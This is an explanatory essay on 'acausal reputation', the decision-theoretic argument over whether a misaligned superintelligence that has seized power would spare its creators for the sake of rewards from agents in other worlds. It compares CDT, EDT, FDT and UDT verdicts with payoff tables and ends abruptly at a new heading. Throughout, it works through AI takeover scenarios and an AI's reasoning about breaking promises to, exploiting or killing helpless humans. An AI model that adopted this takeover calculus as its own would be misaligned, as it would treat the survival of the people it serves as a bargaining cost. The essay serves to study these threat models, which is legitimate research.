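# Acausal reputation: whether agents in other possible worlds give a superintelligence reason to spare its creators

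## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Acausal reputation is the standing that an agent's policy has with others who infer the policy by reasoning and never observe it. A policy is what an agent would do in each situation it could face. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose well. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have used it to ask whether a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds, would have reason to spare its creators. Suppose humans build a superintelligence that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers never intended, and it takes over the world. It now needs nothing from the people who built it, and it could use the matter that makes up their planet for something else, so the natural expectation is that it kills them.

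The argument against that expectation concerns agents in other possible worlds, whom the AI can never meet or signal to. These agents might work out what an AI like this one would do once nobody could stop it. If they care about people in its makers' position, they might spend some of their own resources on the AI's goals, but only if it is the kind of AI that leaves its makers alone. An AI that foresaw this would have a reason to adopt a creator-sparing policy, which means leaving its makers alive and free after taking power, even though this would somewhat hinder its own goals. The dispute is over whether that reason exists and, if so, how strong it is.

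### What ordinary reputation needs

A merchant who honours a contract at a loss usually expects to recover the loss later, because someone saw what he did, will remember it, and will have the chance to deal with him again. If any of these conditions fails, he can't expect his reputation to make up for the loss.

Humans keep promises more often than this account predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their book on superintelligence, attribute this to evolution. They argue that a general distaste for cheating was easier to evolve than honesty limited to cases where a long-term reputation was at stake. They see no reason to expect AI training to produce the same general distaste. Even in humans, it often fails to prevent cheating when one side is much more powerful. European colonists in America, for example, broke treaties with Native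 tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

Without the instinct, an AI would keep a promise only if it gained something by doing so, and a superintelligence with no rivals would gain nothing. Nobody who saw what it did could act on the knowledge, and it would have no future dealings with the survivors, so what they remembered would make no difference to it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that such an AI has no "practical reason to keep its word" and would not give up even small quantities of resources to honour a promise to humans.

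Economists have a less bleak literature on how the strong treat the weak. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) draws on it to model a misaligned, acquisitive superintelligence choosing between trading with humans and stealing from them. Strong parties have tended to treat weaker ones better when jurisdictions compete, when the strong have a stable stake in everything they rule, and when the weak can trade on credit. These mechanisms work through ordinary cause and effect, since the weak keep producing something and the strong stay around to collect it. They don't protect people who have nothing left that the AI wants, which is the case at issue here.

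Yudkowsky and Soares allow one exception, which is that agents who can read each other's minds can make deals that hold without any later punishment. A 2014 paper from their institute, MIRI, studied programs that could inspect each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. One of these, FairBot, cooperates with another program exactly when it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even when they are written in different programming languages. A program that would cheat FairBot gains nothing, because the proof fails and FairBot cheats too. Humans cannot inspect an AI that well, so the AI can cheat them, as a crooked dealer can cheat a buyer who cannot tell a working car from a wreck.

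That last step is a claim about humans, though, and other minds might do better. An agent capable enough to work out what the AI would do does not need to watch it, remember it or deal with it afterwards, or even to be in the same world.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem is the standard model of a choice that someone else has already predicted. William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed it in print in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before the boxes were sealed, a predictor forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take that box alone.

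The argument for taking both boxes is that the opaque box's contents are already fixed, so both boxes together contain $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The argument for taking one box compares expected payoffs. Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy, the same for either choice. Someone who takes one box finds the million with probability *p*, so the expected payoff is *p* × $1,000,000. Someone who takes both finds the million only if the predictor has erred, so the expected payoff is (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. They are equal at *p* = 0.5005, where each is $500,500, so by this argument taking one box has the higher expected payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

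The threshold is so low because the prize is a thousand times the sacrifice. The choice depends on the difference between the chance of finding the million if one takes a single box and the chance if one takes both. That difference is called sensitivity here, written *s*. In Newcomb's problem it equals *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, and taking one box has the higher expected payoff when *s* × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,000, that is, when *s* is above 0.001. A "predictor" that fills the box for everybody has a sensitivity of zero, so the sensible player takes both boxes.

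The computer scientist Gary Drescher has argued that it can be rational to act for the sake of something one's act does not cause. In his 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, he asks the audience to imagine a deterministic universe. Its state a billion years ago either had or lacked the property of leading, by the laws of physics, to his right hand being up now. If he wants the past to have had that property, he only has to raise his hand. Doing so does not change the past or cause anything in it, but he has as much choice about whether the past had that property as he has about his hand. The million dollars in Newcomb's problem depends on the player's choice in the same way. Drescher acknowledges that these intuitions still need a theory. A full defence would have to explain what "would be the case if" means when somebody makes a choice, which he did not do in the talk.

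### Trade without contact

Acausal trade is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has goals of its own and each side predicts the other. LessWrong's *acausal trade* page defines it as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists.

A game with money shows the simplest way this could work. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, adapts it from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people, unable to confer, each send in one letter. A "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other nineteen, and a "D" adds $5 to the sender's own. Whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by sending D than by sending C. Yet if everyone sends D for that reason, each gets only $5, when they could have had $38 each by all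 sending C. If the players know that they think alike about such puzzles, each can treat their own choice as strong evidence of what the others will do, and on that evidence C is better. Hofstadter called this superrationality. The philosopher Leslie (1991) gave a starker example, in which he has an exact double in another half of the universe. If he wants a bird killed there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here, since his double will do the same. Leslie described this as "quasi-causing" the second throw.

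In acausal trade, as LessWrong describes it, the agents can have different goals and designs, provided each can predict the other well enough. In the page's toy example, one kind of agent has a goal that takes a lot of time to achieve, and another has a goal that takes a lot of space. Either may find itself in a universe rich in one resource and poor in the other. An agent without the resource it needs can do little for its own goal but a lot for the other kind's, so both goals are better served if both kinds of agent make a habit of helping.

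Accepting the other side's help and then refusing to help in return might work with an ordinary partner, but it fails here because the other side acts on a forecast of the whole policy, including any plan to cheat at the last moment. According to LessWrong, acausal traders cannot count on reputation for the same reason. That is true of ordinary reputation, which depends on conduct that somebody has seen, but acausal reputation depends on predicted conduct instead.

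The creators whom the AI spares give it nothing in return and may not know that any bargain exists. The AI's reward comes from someone else. Drescher allows for this, pointing out that the person one helps need not be the person whose help one hopes for, and that the potential benefactors may never learn what one did.

### Which other worlds

In this debate, "other worlds" can mean several different things, and the argument is stronger for some than for others. Tegmark (2007), in *The Multiverse Hierarchy*, sorted the physical candidates into four levels.

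The least exotic kind of other world is a region of ordinary space too far away to reach. Light from such regions has not had time to arrive, and it never will if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If space is infinite and matter is spread fairly evenly through it, every possible history happens somewhere. Tegmark crudely estimates that the nearest exact copy of any given reader is about 10^(10^29) metres away. He calls this picture "rather uncontroversial" among cosmologists. The observable part of space looks flat and, on large scales, smooth, which supports the picture but doesn't prove that space is infinite, because observation can only give a lower bound on its size.

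Some theories propose other universes in a stronger sense. In many models of cosmic inflation, the burst of expansion that began the visible universe, space elsewhere is still inflating and keeps forming separate bubbles, some perhaps with different particles or physical constants. Tegmark suggests, more speculatively, that every consistent mathematical structure exists as a physical world with its own basic equations.

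Everett branches come from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which originated with the physicist Hugh Everett. On this interpretation, when a quantum event has two possible outcomes, both happen, and history splits into branches that no longer affect one another. People discussing an AI takeover usually have these worlds in mind, because some branches would share human history up to a few decades ago and then differ in whether the AI turned out well. The argument does not require the many-worlds interpretation, however. Tegmark holds that the branches add nothing qualitatively new to the variety already found in distant regions of space and other bubble universes. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physics with enough agents in it, including a single very large universe.

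The last kind of world is only logically possible. An AI can assign probabilities to whether other universes exist, or to the result of an enormous calculation, even if it doesn't know the answer. LessWrong uses the term "impossible possible worlds" for a way of modelling such probabilities. In a world of this kind, an agent that would reward the AI may never have existed, in which case nobody ever gives the reward. The AI would count that reward only if it followed the policy that looked best before it learned which world was real, which is a much larger commitment than believing in distant galaxies.

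If there are infinitely many worlds, the argument cannot rely on counting them, because there would be infinitely many in which AIs spare their creators and infinitely many in which they do not. It needs a measure, which is the weight that a world or branch carries when outcomes across many worlds are added up. Quantum mechanics supplies one for Everett branches. Tegmark notes that for some other multiverse theories, finding the right measure is a serious, unsolved problem.

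### How the argument took shape

Drescher defended cooperation without causal influence in his book *Good and Real* (2006), as part of a wider attempt to fit choice and ethics into a mechanical universe. In 2007 Rolf Nelson used related reasoning on the SL4 message board to propose deterring a rogue AI by making it suspect that it was in a simulation. In *Superintelligence* (2014) the philosopher Nick Bostrom briefly discussed "anthropic capture", which the EA Forum defines as a method of control in which an AI thinks it might be in a simulation and tries to behave in ways the simulators would reward. Oesterheld's 2017 paper started a line of work on cooperation across large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published the paper under an earlier name, lists further studies up to 2025 but says the subject is not currently among its research priorities. None of those studies settled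 whether an AI has reason to spare the humans it conquers. In 2022 Soares argued that decision theory gives a misaligned AI no reason to be nice to its makers. Matolcsi replied in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) that Soares had refuted only the weaker versions of the opposing argument, and offered a stronger one in which humans who succeed at alignment reward AIs that spare their own makers. Matolcsi does not claim that the parts are new. He had heard bits of the argument from various people and was frustrated that nobody had written it up.

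### The premises

Here, a "lost world" is one where a misaligned AI has taken over, and a "rewarding world" is one whose rulers reward AIs in other worlds for sparing their creators. The argument needs six premises.

1. Some agents in other worlds care whether the creators of a misaligned AI live or die. They may be humans whose own AI turned out well, or aliens with some sympathy for species that got into trouble.
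2. These agents have resources to offer, after meeting whatever other demands they face.
3. They can predict this AI's policy well enough for the reward to depend on it.
4. They would actually pay, and not merely approve of the idea.
5. The AI values what they pay with, even though it will never see any of it. For the stock example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, this means that paperclips in another universe count.
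6. The AI's decision theory lets it treat such a reward as a reason, although sparing its creators does not cause the reward.

If all six hold, the AI has some reason to adopt a creator-sparing policy, but they do not show that the reason is strong enough to act on. A paperclip maximizer that gives up a planet is certain to lose the paperclips it could have made from it, so giving up the planet makes sense only if it expects to gain more in return.

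A civilization might offer the AI more than the planet is worth to it because of what that civilization values. Matolcsi observes that some people value each extra planet less as they acquire more of them. A civilization with billions of planets might hardly miss ten, and might care a lot that people much like its own members go on living. The AI in his example values every planet equally, so it gains by receiving ten planets in exchange for one. Matolcsi concedes that someone who also values every planet equally, because each could hold the same number of happy lives, would consider this a bad deal for the civilization offering the planets.

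### When sparing pays

Whether the AI has reason to spare its creators depends on four quantities. Let *c* be the value the AI gives up by sparing them. Let *R* be the reward that each rewarding world provides, in the same units as *c*. Let *m* be the total measure of the rewarding worlds divided by that of the lost worlds. Let *s* be the sensitivity, as in Newcomb's problem, which is how much likelier the reward is if this AI would spare its creators than if it would not.

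A policy applies everywhere at once. An AI with a creator-sparing policy gives up *c* in every lost world where it finds itself in power. If those worlds have total measure *L*, the policy costs *L* × *c*. On the other side, paying worlds with total measure *P* each hand over *R*, and the policy raises the chance that they do so by *s*, for an expected gain of *P* × *s* × *R*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the condition. The AI spares its creators if

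*m* × *s* × *R* > *c*.

Newcomb's problem is the special case with *m* equal to 1, a cost of $1,000 and a reward of $1,000,000.

Suppose humanity succeeds at alignment in 10% of the relevant worlds, by measure, and loses control to an AI of this sort in the other 90%. Suppose also that humanity makes the trade in every world where it succeeds. Then *m* is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. If humanity offers what Matolcsi proposes, 10 planets for 1 spared, the condition becomes (1/9) × *s* × 10 > 1, so *s* must be above 0.9. If humanity is equally good at recognizing AIs that would spare and AIs that would not, it has to be right more than 95% of the time. In Newcomb's problem 50.05% was enough. The requirement is higher here because there are nine lost worlds for every successful one, so the first 9 of the 10 planets only make up for the one the AI spares.

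Matolcsi acknowledges that 10 is a made-up number, and says that those offering the reward could raise the total if success turned out to be rare. The table shows how the requirement changes with the odds of success and the size of the reward, assuming the superintelligence gives up one planet.

| Share of worlds where alignment succeeds | *m* | Reward needed even with perfect prediction | *s* needed at 10 planets | *s* needed at 1,000 planets |
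|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | over 1 planet | over 0.1 | over 0.001 |
| 10% | 1/9 | over 9 planets | over 0.9 | over 0.009 |
| 1% | 1/99 | over 99 planets | impossible | over 0.099 |
| 0.1% | 1/999 | over 999 planets | impossible | over 0.999 |

A civilization that commands many galaxies could easily provide a thousand planets, so at these odds the argument is unlikely to fail for lack of matter. It could fail for that reason if either the odds or the sensitivity were as small as one in a billion billion.

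The arithmetic rests on strong assumptions. One is that value is linear in resources, so ten planets are worth exactly ten times as much as one. An AI that wanted only to survive, or to finish some limited task, would have little use for another planet, and anyone trying to reward it would have to offer something else, such as a better chance of survival. Another assumption is that the AI weighs all worlds by their measure, with no preference for its own. If it cares only about what happens in its own world, *R* is zero to it, however many planets are handed over.

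Sparing its creators may also require the AI to give up more than a planet. If it could reach the stars soonest by stripping the Earth for materials, then *c* includes whatever it loses by starting later. *R* includes only the resources that another world devotes to this AI's goals. A world that wants to reward a hundred AIs with a hundred different goals has to divide its resources among them.

Doubts about whether the agents offering the reward exist, care, have the resources and would follow through all lower *m* or *R*, and a larger reward from those who do deliver can make up for this. But a larger reward doesn't help if the AI's decision theory gives no weight to rewards that its choice does not cause. An AI that reasons like the player who takes both boxes gains the planet by keeping it, whether or not the reward comes, and believes that keeping it doesn't reduce the reward.

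## Which decision theories the argument needs

An AI's decision theory determines whether it should count a reward that its choice does not cause. Applying each of the main decision theories to the same case shows where they differ.

Suppose an AI knows that its creators have lost control of it and are at its mercy. It values planets equally wherever they are, and it must give up one planet to spare its creators. The rulers of another world, in a region of space the AI can never reach, reward AIs elsewhere for sparing their creators. They have already predicted what this AI will do, with 99% accuracy whichever choice it makes. If they predict that it will spare its creators, they devote ten planets to its goals. The two worlds have equal measure. The AI knows all this except what the rulers predicted.

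### The calculations

The theories share a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the common rule as choosing the act *a* with the highest expected utility,

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* ↪ *o*; *x*) × U(*o*).

Here *o* ranges over the possible outcomes, U(*o*) is how much the agent values each one, and *x* is what it has observed. The arrow means that *o* would happen if the agent did *a*. The theories differ in how they determine what would happen.

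An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) treats everything its act does not cause as fixed, including the rulers' prediction. Let *q* be the AI's probability that they predicted it would spare. Sparing is worth 10*q* planets and killing is worth 10*q* + 1, so the AI kills whatever *q* is. The rulers will nearly always have foreseen this, so such an AI averages 0.01 × 10 + 1, or 1.1 planets.

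An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news. If the AI spares its creators, it can be 99% confident that the rulers predicted this, so sparing them is worth 0.99 × 10, or 9.9 planets. If it kills them, it has the planet and a 1% chance of the reward, which together are worth 1.1 planets, so an EDT agent spares them.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that others may be running or predicting the same procedure. When it considers a different output, it assumes the prediction would differ too. The totals are again 9.9 and 1.1, so an FDT agent also spares its creators.

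In updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed, the agent chooses a whole policy using the probabilities it held before it observed anything. Suppose it initially gave the lost world and the paying world a probability of one half each. A policy of sparing is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 9.9 = 4.95 planets, and a policy of killing is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.55. Both figures are half of what FDT gave, so UDT also favors sparing. The two theories are closely related, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention that in their preferred version of FDT the agent also chooses among policies.

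### What has to connect the choice to the payment

EDT and FDT agree here for different reasons. For an EDT agent, a correlation is enough. In the standard smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and almost always gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke, because abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. An AI could face a similar problem if gentle AIs and generous civilizations tend to arise in the same universes, and these civilizations give planets to every AI they can think of, whatever it did. An EDT agent might then spare its creators because doing so would be evidence that it will get planets, even though nobody was rewarding it for sparing them.

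An FDT agent has a reason to spare its creators only if the rulers' reward depends on its decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this kind of dependence to two calculators working out 6288 + 1048 on different sides of the universe, built by species that discovered arithmetic independently. Anyone who sees 7336 on one can be almost sure what the other shows. Neither display causes the other, but both depend on the same sum. The rulers' model of the AI is like the second calculator, and an imperfect model weakens the dependence but doesn't remove it. If two calculators both happen to be pink, their colours don't depend on each other. Likewise, a lucky guess by the rulers wouldn't depend on the AI's decision procedure, so it would give an FDT agent no reason to spare its creators.

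Self-knowledge can remove an EDT agent's reason to spare its creators. In the smoking lesion problem, someone who already feels a craving for cigarettes learns nothing more about the lesion by smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some versions of EDT reason this way, and that agents following them smoke and also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. An AI that could read its own code might know, before acting, everything the rulers based their prediction on. Its choice would then give it no further evidence about what they predicted.

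Some philosophers hold that only the causal effects of a choice should matter. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) defends CDT with a series of problems that leads from smoking to Newcomb's problem, by way of an "impersonal" version in which the prediction is the same for all players. Anyone who would smoke but take only one box has to explain where in the series the right answer changes. An FDT agent can reply that it changes when the prediction begins to depend on the player's own decision procedure. The impersonal version also matters for creator-sparing, because if rulers made a single forecast for all misaligned AIs, each AI would have little influence over its own reward unless most of them reasoned alike.

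### If the AI learns what the rulers did

A superintelligence that is good at predicting others might work out whether the rulers gave it the reward. If they did, it already has ten planets' worth, and killing its creators would make eleven. If they didn't, killing its creators gets it one planet and sparing them gets it none. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) or evidential decision theory (EDT) would kill them in both cases.

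Drescher devised a version of Newcomb's problem with this structure, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in one box only if it expects the player, on seeing both boxes full, to leave the $1,000 in the other. CDT and EDT agents who see two full boxes take both, while an FDT agent leaves the $1,000. Players who would leave it are much richer on average, although the choice looks perverse. With a 99% accurate predictor, someone who leaves the $1,000 only when the other box is full averages 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Someone who always takes both averages 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000.

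Yudkowsky and Soares present the same choice in another setting. A driver who can detect lies with 99% accuracy finds a person dying in the desert and offers a ride in return for $1,000 on arrival. CDT and EDT agents would keep the money once they were safe, so the driver leaves them to die. Many people think it rational to pay the driver but also rational to take both transparent boxes, although the two problems are equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust.

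An EDT agent can still earn the reward. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, it would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether the box was full. By the same reasoning, an EDT superintelligence could irrevocably commit to sparing its creators before trying to work out what the rulers had done. An FDT agent would not need the blindfold, because it acts as it would have committed itself to act.

### If the paying world does not exist

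In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. It lands tails, and Omega asks you for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay the $100 on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of −$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950, but now that the coin has landed tails, paying just costs you $100.

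Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in almost all other Everett branches and that the player does not care about the exceptions, which rules out paying for the sake of copies in branches where it landed heads. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay and a UDT agent pays. The reasoning in *Another attempt to explain UDT* is that the decision affects both the heads universe and the tails universe, and a UDT agent doesn't discard one of them when it learns which is real.

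The creator-sparing case becomes a counterfactual mugging if only one of the two worlds exists. Suppose the AI first thought it equally likely that humanity would succeed at alignment or lose control, and it now finds that humanity lost control, so there are no rulers anywhere to reward it. An EDT agent that takes this into account kills, because it gets one planet by killing and nothing by sparing. A UDT agent spares, because it still compares 4.95 for sparing with 0.55 for killing.

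These cases separate two conditions that people often confuse, caring about what happens in other worlds and being updateless. An AI meets the first condition if it values planets in other worlds. Such an AI will still spare its creators in the original case even if it updates on everything it learns, because the world that rewards sparing is real and the AI doesn't know what that world's rulers did. Being updateless makes a difference only if the AI has found out what the rulers did, or that they don't exist.

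If an AI doesn't care what happens in other possible worlds, being updateless doesn't make up for that. Rulers in another world who want to reward it for sparing its creators still have nothing to offer it, unless they build a copy of it there to receive the reward.

Another difficulty is that an updateless agent must consider everyone who might have responded to its policy. Commenters on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the chance of meeting No-mega is *p* and the chance of facing Omega's offer is 1 − *p*. A policy of paying Omega is then worth (1 − *p*) × $4,950 and a policy of refusing is worth *p* × $10,000, so paying is better only if *p* is below about 33%. An updateless AI would likewise have to weigh imaginary civilizations that reward killing against those that reward sparing. If none of them exist, it can rely only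 on its initial probabilities.

### The rock marked "cooperate"

Soares uses "logical decision theory" (LDT) to mean the correct theory that FDT and UDT are attempts to state. His 2022 essay argues against the belief that LDT agents are friendly by nature. An LDT agent leaves money behind in Newcomb's problem only because it ends up with more by doing so, and it takes both boxes if nobody predicted its choice.

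In the prisoner's dilemma, whether an agent following logical decision theory (LDT) cooperates depends on whether the other player's choice is linked to its own. Yudkowsky and Soares use a version in which two players get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. An LDT agent cooperates with an exact psychological twin because the twin's choice will match its own. It defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it and collects the extra $1,000, since the rock "cooperates" whatever the agent does.

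Soares says that humans who release an AI they don't understand are in the rock's position. They may decide that a 50% chance of it sharing half the universe with them is a good enough bet. But they would also have released an AI that looked the same to them and meant to keep everything, so the AI loses nothing by keeping everything.

He allows one exception. Suppose 10% of an agent's opponents are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate both with them and with a rock. With the payoffs above, an agent that cooperates with everyone averages $1,000,000. An agent that exploits the rocks gets $1,001,000 from each of them but only $1,000 from everyone else, for an average of $101,000. The acausal reputation argument depends on this exception. The creators are the rocks, and the worlds that reward an AI for sparing them are the other opponents.

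Soares doubts that the real population of agents is like this. Opponents count in proportion to what they can offer, and he expects few of them to punish an AI for exploiting the helpless. He was also considering a demand for half the reachable universe, which would take an enormous reward to offset. A demand for a single planet would take a much smaller one. However small the demand, though, he is right that an LDT agent spares its creators only if someone will reward it for doing so.

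### Schwarz's objections to FDT

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, which rejected it, and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks functional decision theory (FDT) gives absurd advice. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1 to keep quiet about something that would ruin you. An FDT agent refuses, because people known to refuse rarely face blackmail. Schwarz replies that you are already being blackmailed, and avoiding that "isn't on the table". On his view, an AI in a lost world should likewise consider only what its act can still change, and so should take the planet. He admits he can't prove this from premises both sides accept.

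Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT mainly on the grounds that FDT agents end up with more. Schwarz argues that this depends on how one measures success. Anyone facing two full transparent boxes does better by taking both, so FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often they face two full boxes. One commenter replied that this should count, because FDT agents rarely get into the situations in which they do worse. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to compare theories within each problem, regardless of how the agent came to face it. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) proposes a measure closer to the commenter's, which is how well a whole population of agents does when a decision theory is imposed on it. The argument for sparing the AI's creators needs a measure like this, because the AI loses its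 planet in one world and gains its reward in another.

Schwarz thinks FDT can fail even when judged by its results. He imagines a man deciding whether to have children, who knows they would make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have existed, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore tells him to have children, which makes him miserable, while a CDT agent in his place would stay childless and be content.

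Schwarz also questions whether FDT is well defined. A decision procedure is a mathematical function, so if it outputs "kill", the supposition that it outputs "spare" is mathematically false. In ordinary logic anything follows from a falsehood, including that the AI gets ten planets and that it gets none. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but they regard the gap as technical. They argue that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and that an agent only needs to know how a particular prediction would change.

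Schwarz asks what else would change if the AI's decision procedure spared its creators. If the same procedure would also make concessions to every other weak party the AI meets, the AI would give up much more than one planet.

EDT avoids this problem because an EDT agent only needs to estimate how likely the reward is given that it spares its creators. An EDT agent also spares them in the original case, so the argument could still work if FDT fails. But it would not work if Schwarz is right about CDT.

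### Caring only about the real world

Other critics accept that a choice can matter without causing anything, but reject updatelessness. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats a person before and after learning something as two decision-makers with different evidence. The earlier one may bind the later one if it has a way to, but forming an intention is not enough. DiGiovanni draws on the philosopher Brian Hedden's "time-slice rationality", the view that what is rational for you now does not depend on what you planned earlier.

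The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked why the traveller in the desert, if he would gladly rig up a bomb to force himself to pay the driver later, shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a parallel case in which the traveller's mother, who values his survival as much as he does, meets the two of them in the city. The driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to do it because her son is already safe, and DiGiovanni thinks the traveller has no more reason to pay than she has to burn the money.

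The original case still works under this view. A commenter on the essay describes an FDT agent that judges each moment separately. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one box when the boxes are opaque and both when they are transparent, and it refuses to pay the counterfactual mugger. Such an AI would spare its creators as long as the paying world existed and the AI did not yet know what the rulers had done. DiGiovanni, who favours EDT, reaches a similar position in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. An agent that can commit before the coin toss to paying the mugger should do so, but an agent "born into" the problem should not pay. Asked about worlds that might have existed but don't, he replied that he doesn't care about them.

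In the comments on that essay, someone objected that an agent often has reason to make itself updateless, to stop its future self from acting against its present wishes. Most minds would then descend from agents that had done this, and it would be odd if nearly all of them reasoned incorrectly. DiGiovanni answered that, unlike those minds, he is not bound by what a predecessor did. If he made himself updateless, he would use the probabilities he held at that time, which would reflect everything he had learned by then. On this view, an AI that made itself updateless after taking over would still treat its victory as settled.

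In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) argues that rationality does make demands across time. He holds that there are compelling norms on how beliefs change, strong enough that rational belief need not always match one's current evidence. But his argument concerns belief, so someone could accept it and still refuse to give something up for the sake of a world that does not exist.

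In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai himself now doubts whether UDT is even on the right track, and lists several unsolved problems. One is that humans seem to have indexical values, such as caring especially about themselves or their own world, while UDT assumes that the agent has none. Another is that when a few CDT agents play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas among many UDT agents who can't recognize them, the CDT agents do better. AIs that kill their creators could benefit in the same way if the rulers of worlds that reward AIs for sparing their creators couldn't tell which AIs had done so.

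In a comment on Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Dai said that UDT still seemed better than any other specific approach he knew, but that he no longer fully endorsed it. He objected more strongly to building it into AIs, which might then never abandon it.

### Deals made before the AI existed

Some versions of acausal trade ask agents to honour a bargain they would have made before anyone knew who would exist. Stuart Armstrong objected to this in a 2017 AI Alignment Forum post. In his example, Omega tells you there was a 50% chance that someone with "radically different and stupid" values would have been born in your place. If you two could have negotiated beforehand, you might have agreed that whoever was born would do something for the other's values. But you were born, and you gain nothing by keeping an agreement that nobody made. Armstrong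 compares this to insurance sold too late.

He contrasts the deal with Newcomb's problem, where an agent profits from being the sort that takes one box. An agent that thinks about the counterfactual mugging in advance also has a reason to become the sort that pays. But if it first hears of the game when Omega announces tails, it was lucky to avoid a bad deal. Armstrong makes the same point with arithmetic. Suppose Omega wants its $100 because 17 × 19 is 323. You may not know at first whether that is right, but it would be silly to commit to paying when you could just check. An agent that can rewrite itself may avoid this situation by preparing early, but it can't prepare before it exists.

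A bargain between humanity and every AI that might replace it would be insurance of this kind. An AI that first considers the bargain after taking over already knows that it exists and that it won. It might be able to commit earlier, during training, while it was still unsure whether its makers would catch it. Matolcsi's proposal doesn't have to rely on this early commitment. Armstrong makes an exception for worlds that really exist and that the agent cares about, because dealing with them is ordinary acausal trade. He also says that an agent may have reason to agree if it can't tell whether it is a simulation taking part in the negotiation.

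### Whether a CDT agent would change its own theory

CDT agents have a reason to stop using CDT. If a predictor will examine one tomorrow, the agent can cause the predictor to put in the million by turning itself into a one-boxer today. Yudkowsky and Soares note that by CDT's own standards the agent should make this change for future problems but keep using CDT in any already under way. Armstrong calls the resulting agent clunky, because it takes one box if the predictor knew about the change and both boxes if the prediction came earlier.

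This doesn't help in the original case. The world offering the reward is permanently out of reach, so nothing the AI does at any time can change what that world's rulers predict. The same is true of Everett branches that split off decades before anyone built the AI. The change could affect only people whose own history includes it. Suppose an AI rewrites itself during training, and history then splits into one branch where it takes over and another where its developers catch it. The developers can examine the rewritten AI, so the rewrite affects what they find. A CDT agent might therefore make itself into one that spares its creators, in order to earn a reward from developers like these. It would have to do so before the branches split.

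How much this matters depends on which decision theory the first AI to take over would use. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance it would use something like CDT, which he considers very common among humans. A commenter replied that the way people respond to threats shows otherwise. Matolcsi wants successful civilizations to run simulations partly because a CDT agent that thinks it may be in one has an ordinary causal reason to behave well.

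The table lists the verdicts, assuming that the reward is large enough to satisfy *m* × *s* × *R* > *c* and ignoring simulations.

| Theory | Extra assumption needed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | None is enough if the AI cannot affect the paying world | Kills |
| CDT, with a chance to rewrite itself | The prediction is an effect of the rewrite | Spares, but only for the sake of those predictors |
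| EDT | The paying world is real, the AI cares about it and doesn't know what its rulers did, and sparing is evidence of the reward | Spares |
| FDT, judging each moment separately | The paying world is real, the AI cares about it and doesn't know what its rulers did, and the reward depends on its decision procedure | Spares |
| FDT choosing policies, or UDT | The paying world is real, the AI cares about it, and the reward depends on its policy | Spares, even if it knows what the rulers did |
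| UDT, when the paying world isn't real | The AI also values what would have happened in worlds that don't exist | Spares |

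## Payments from worlds where alignment succeeded

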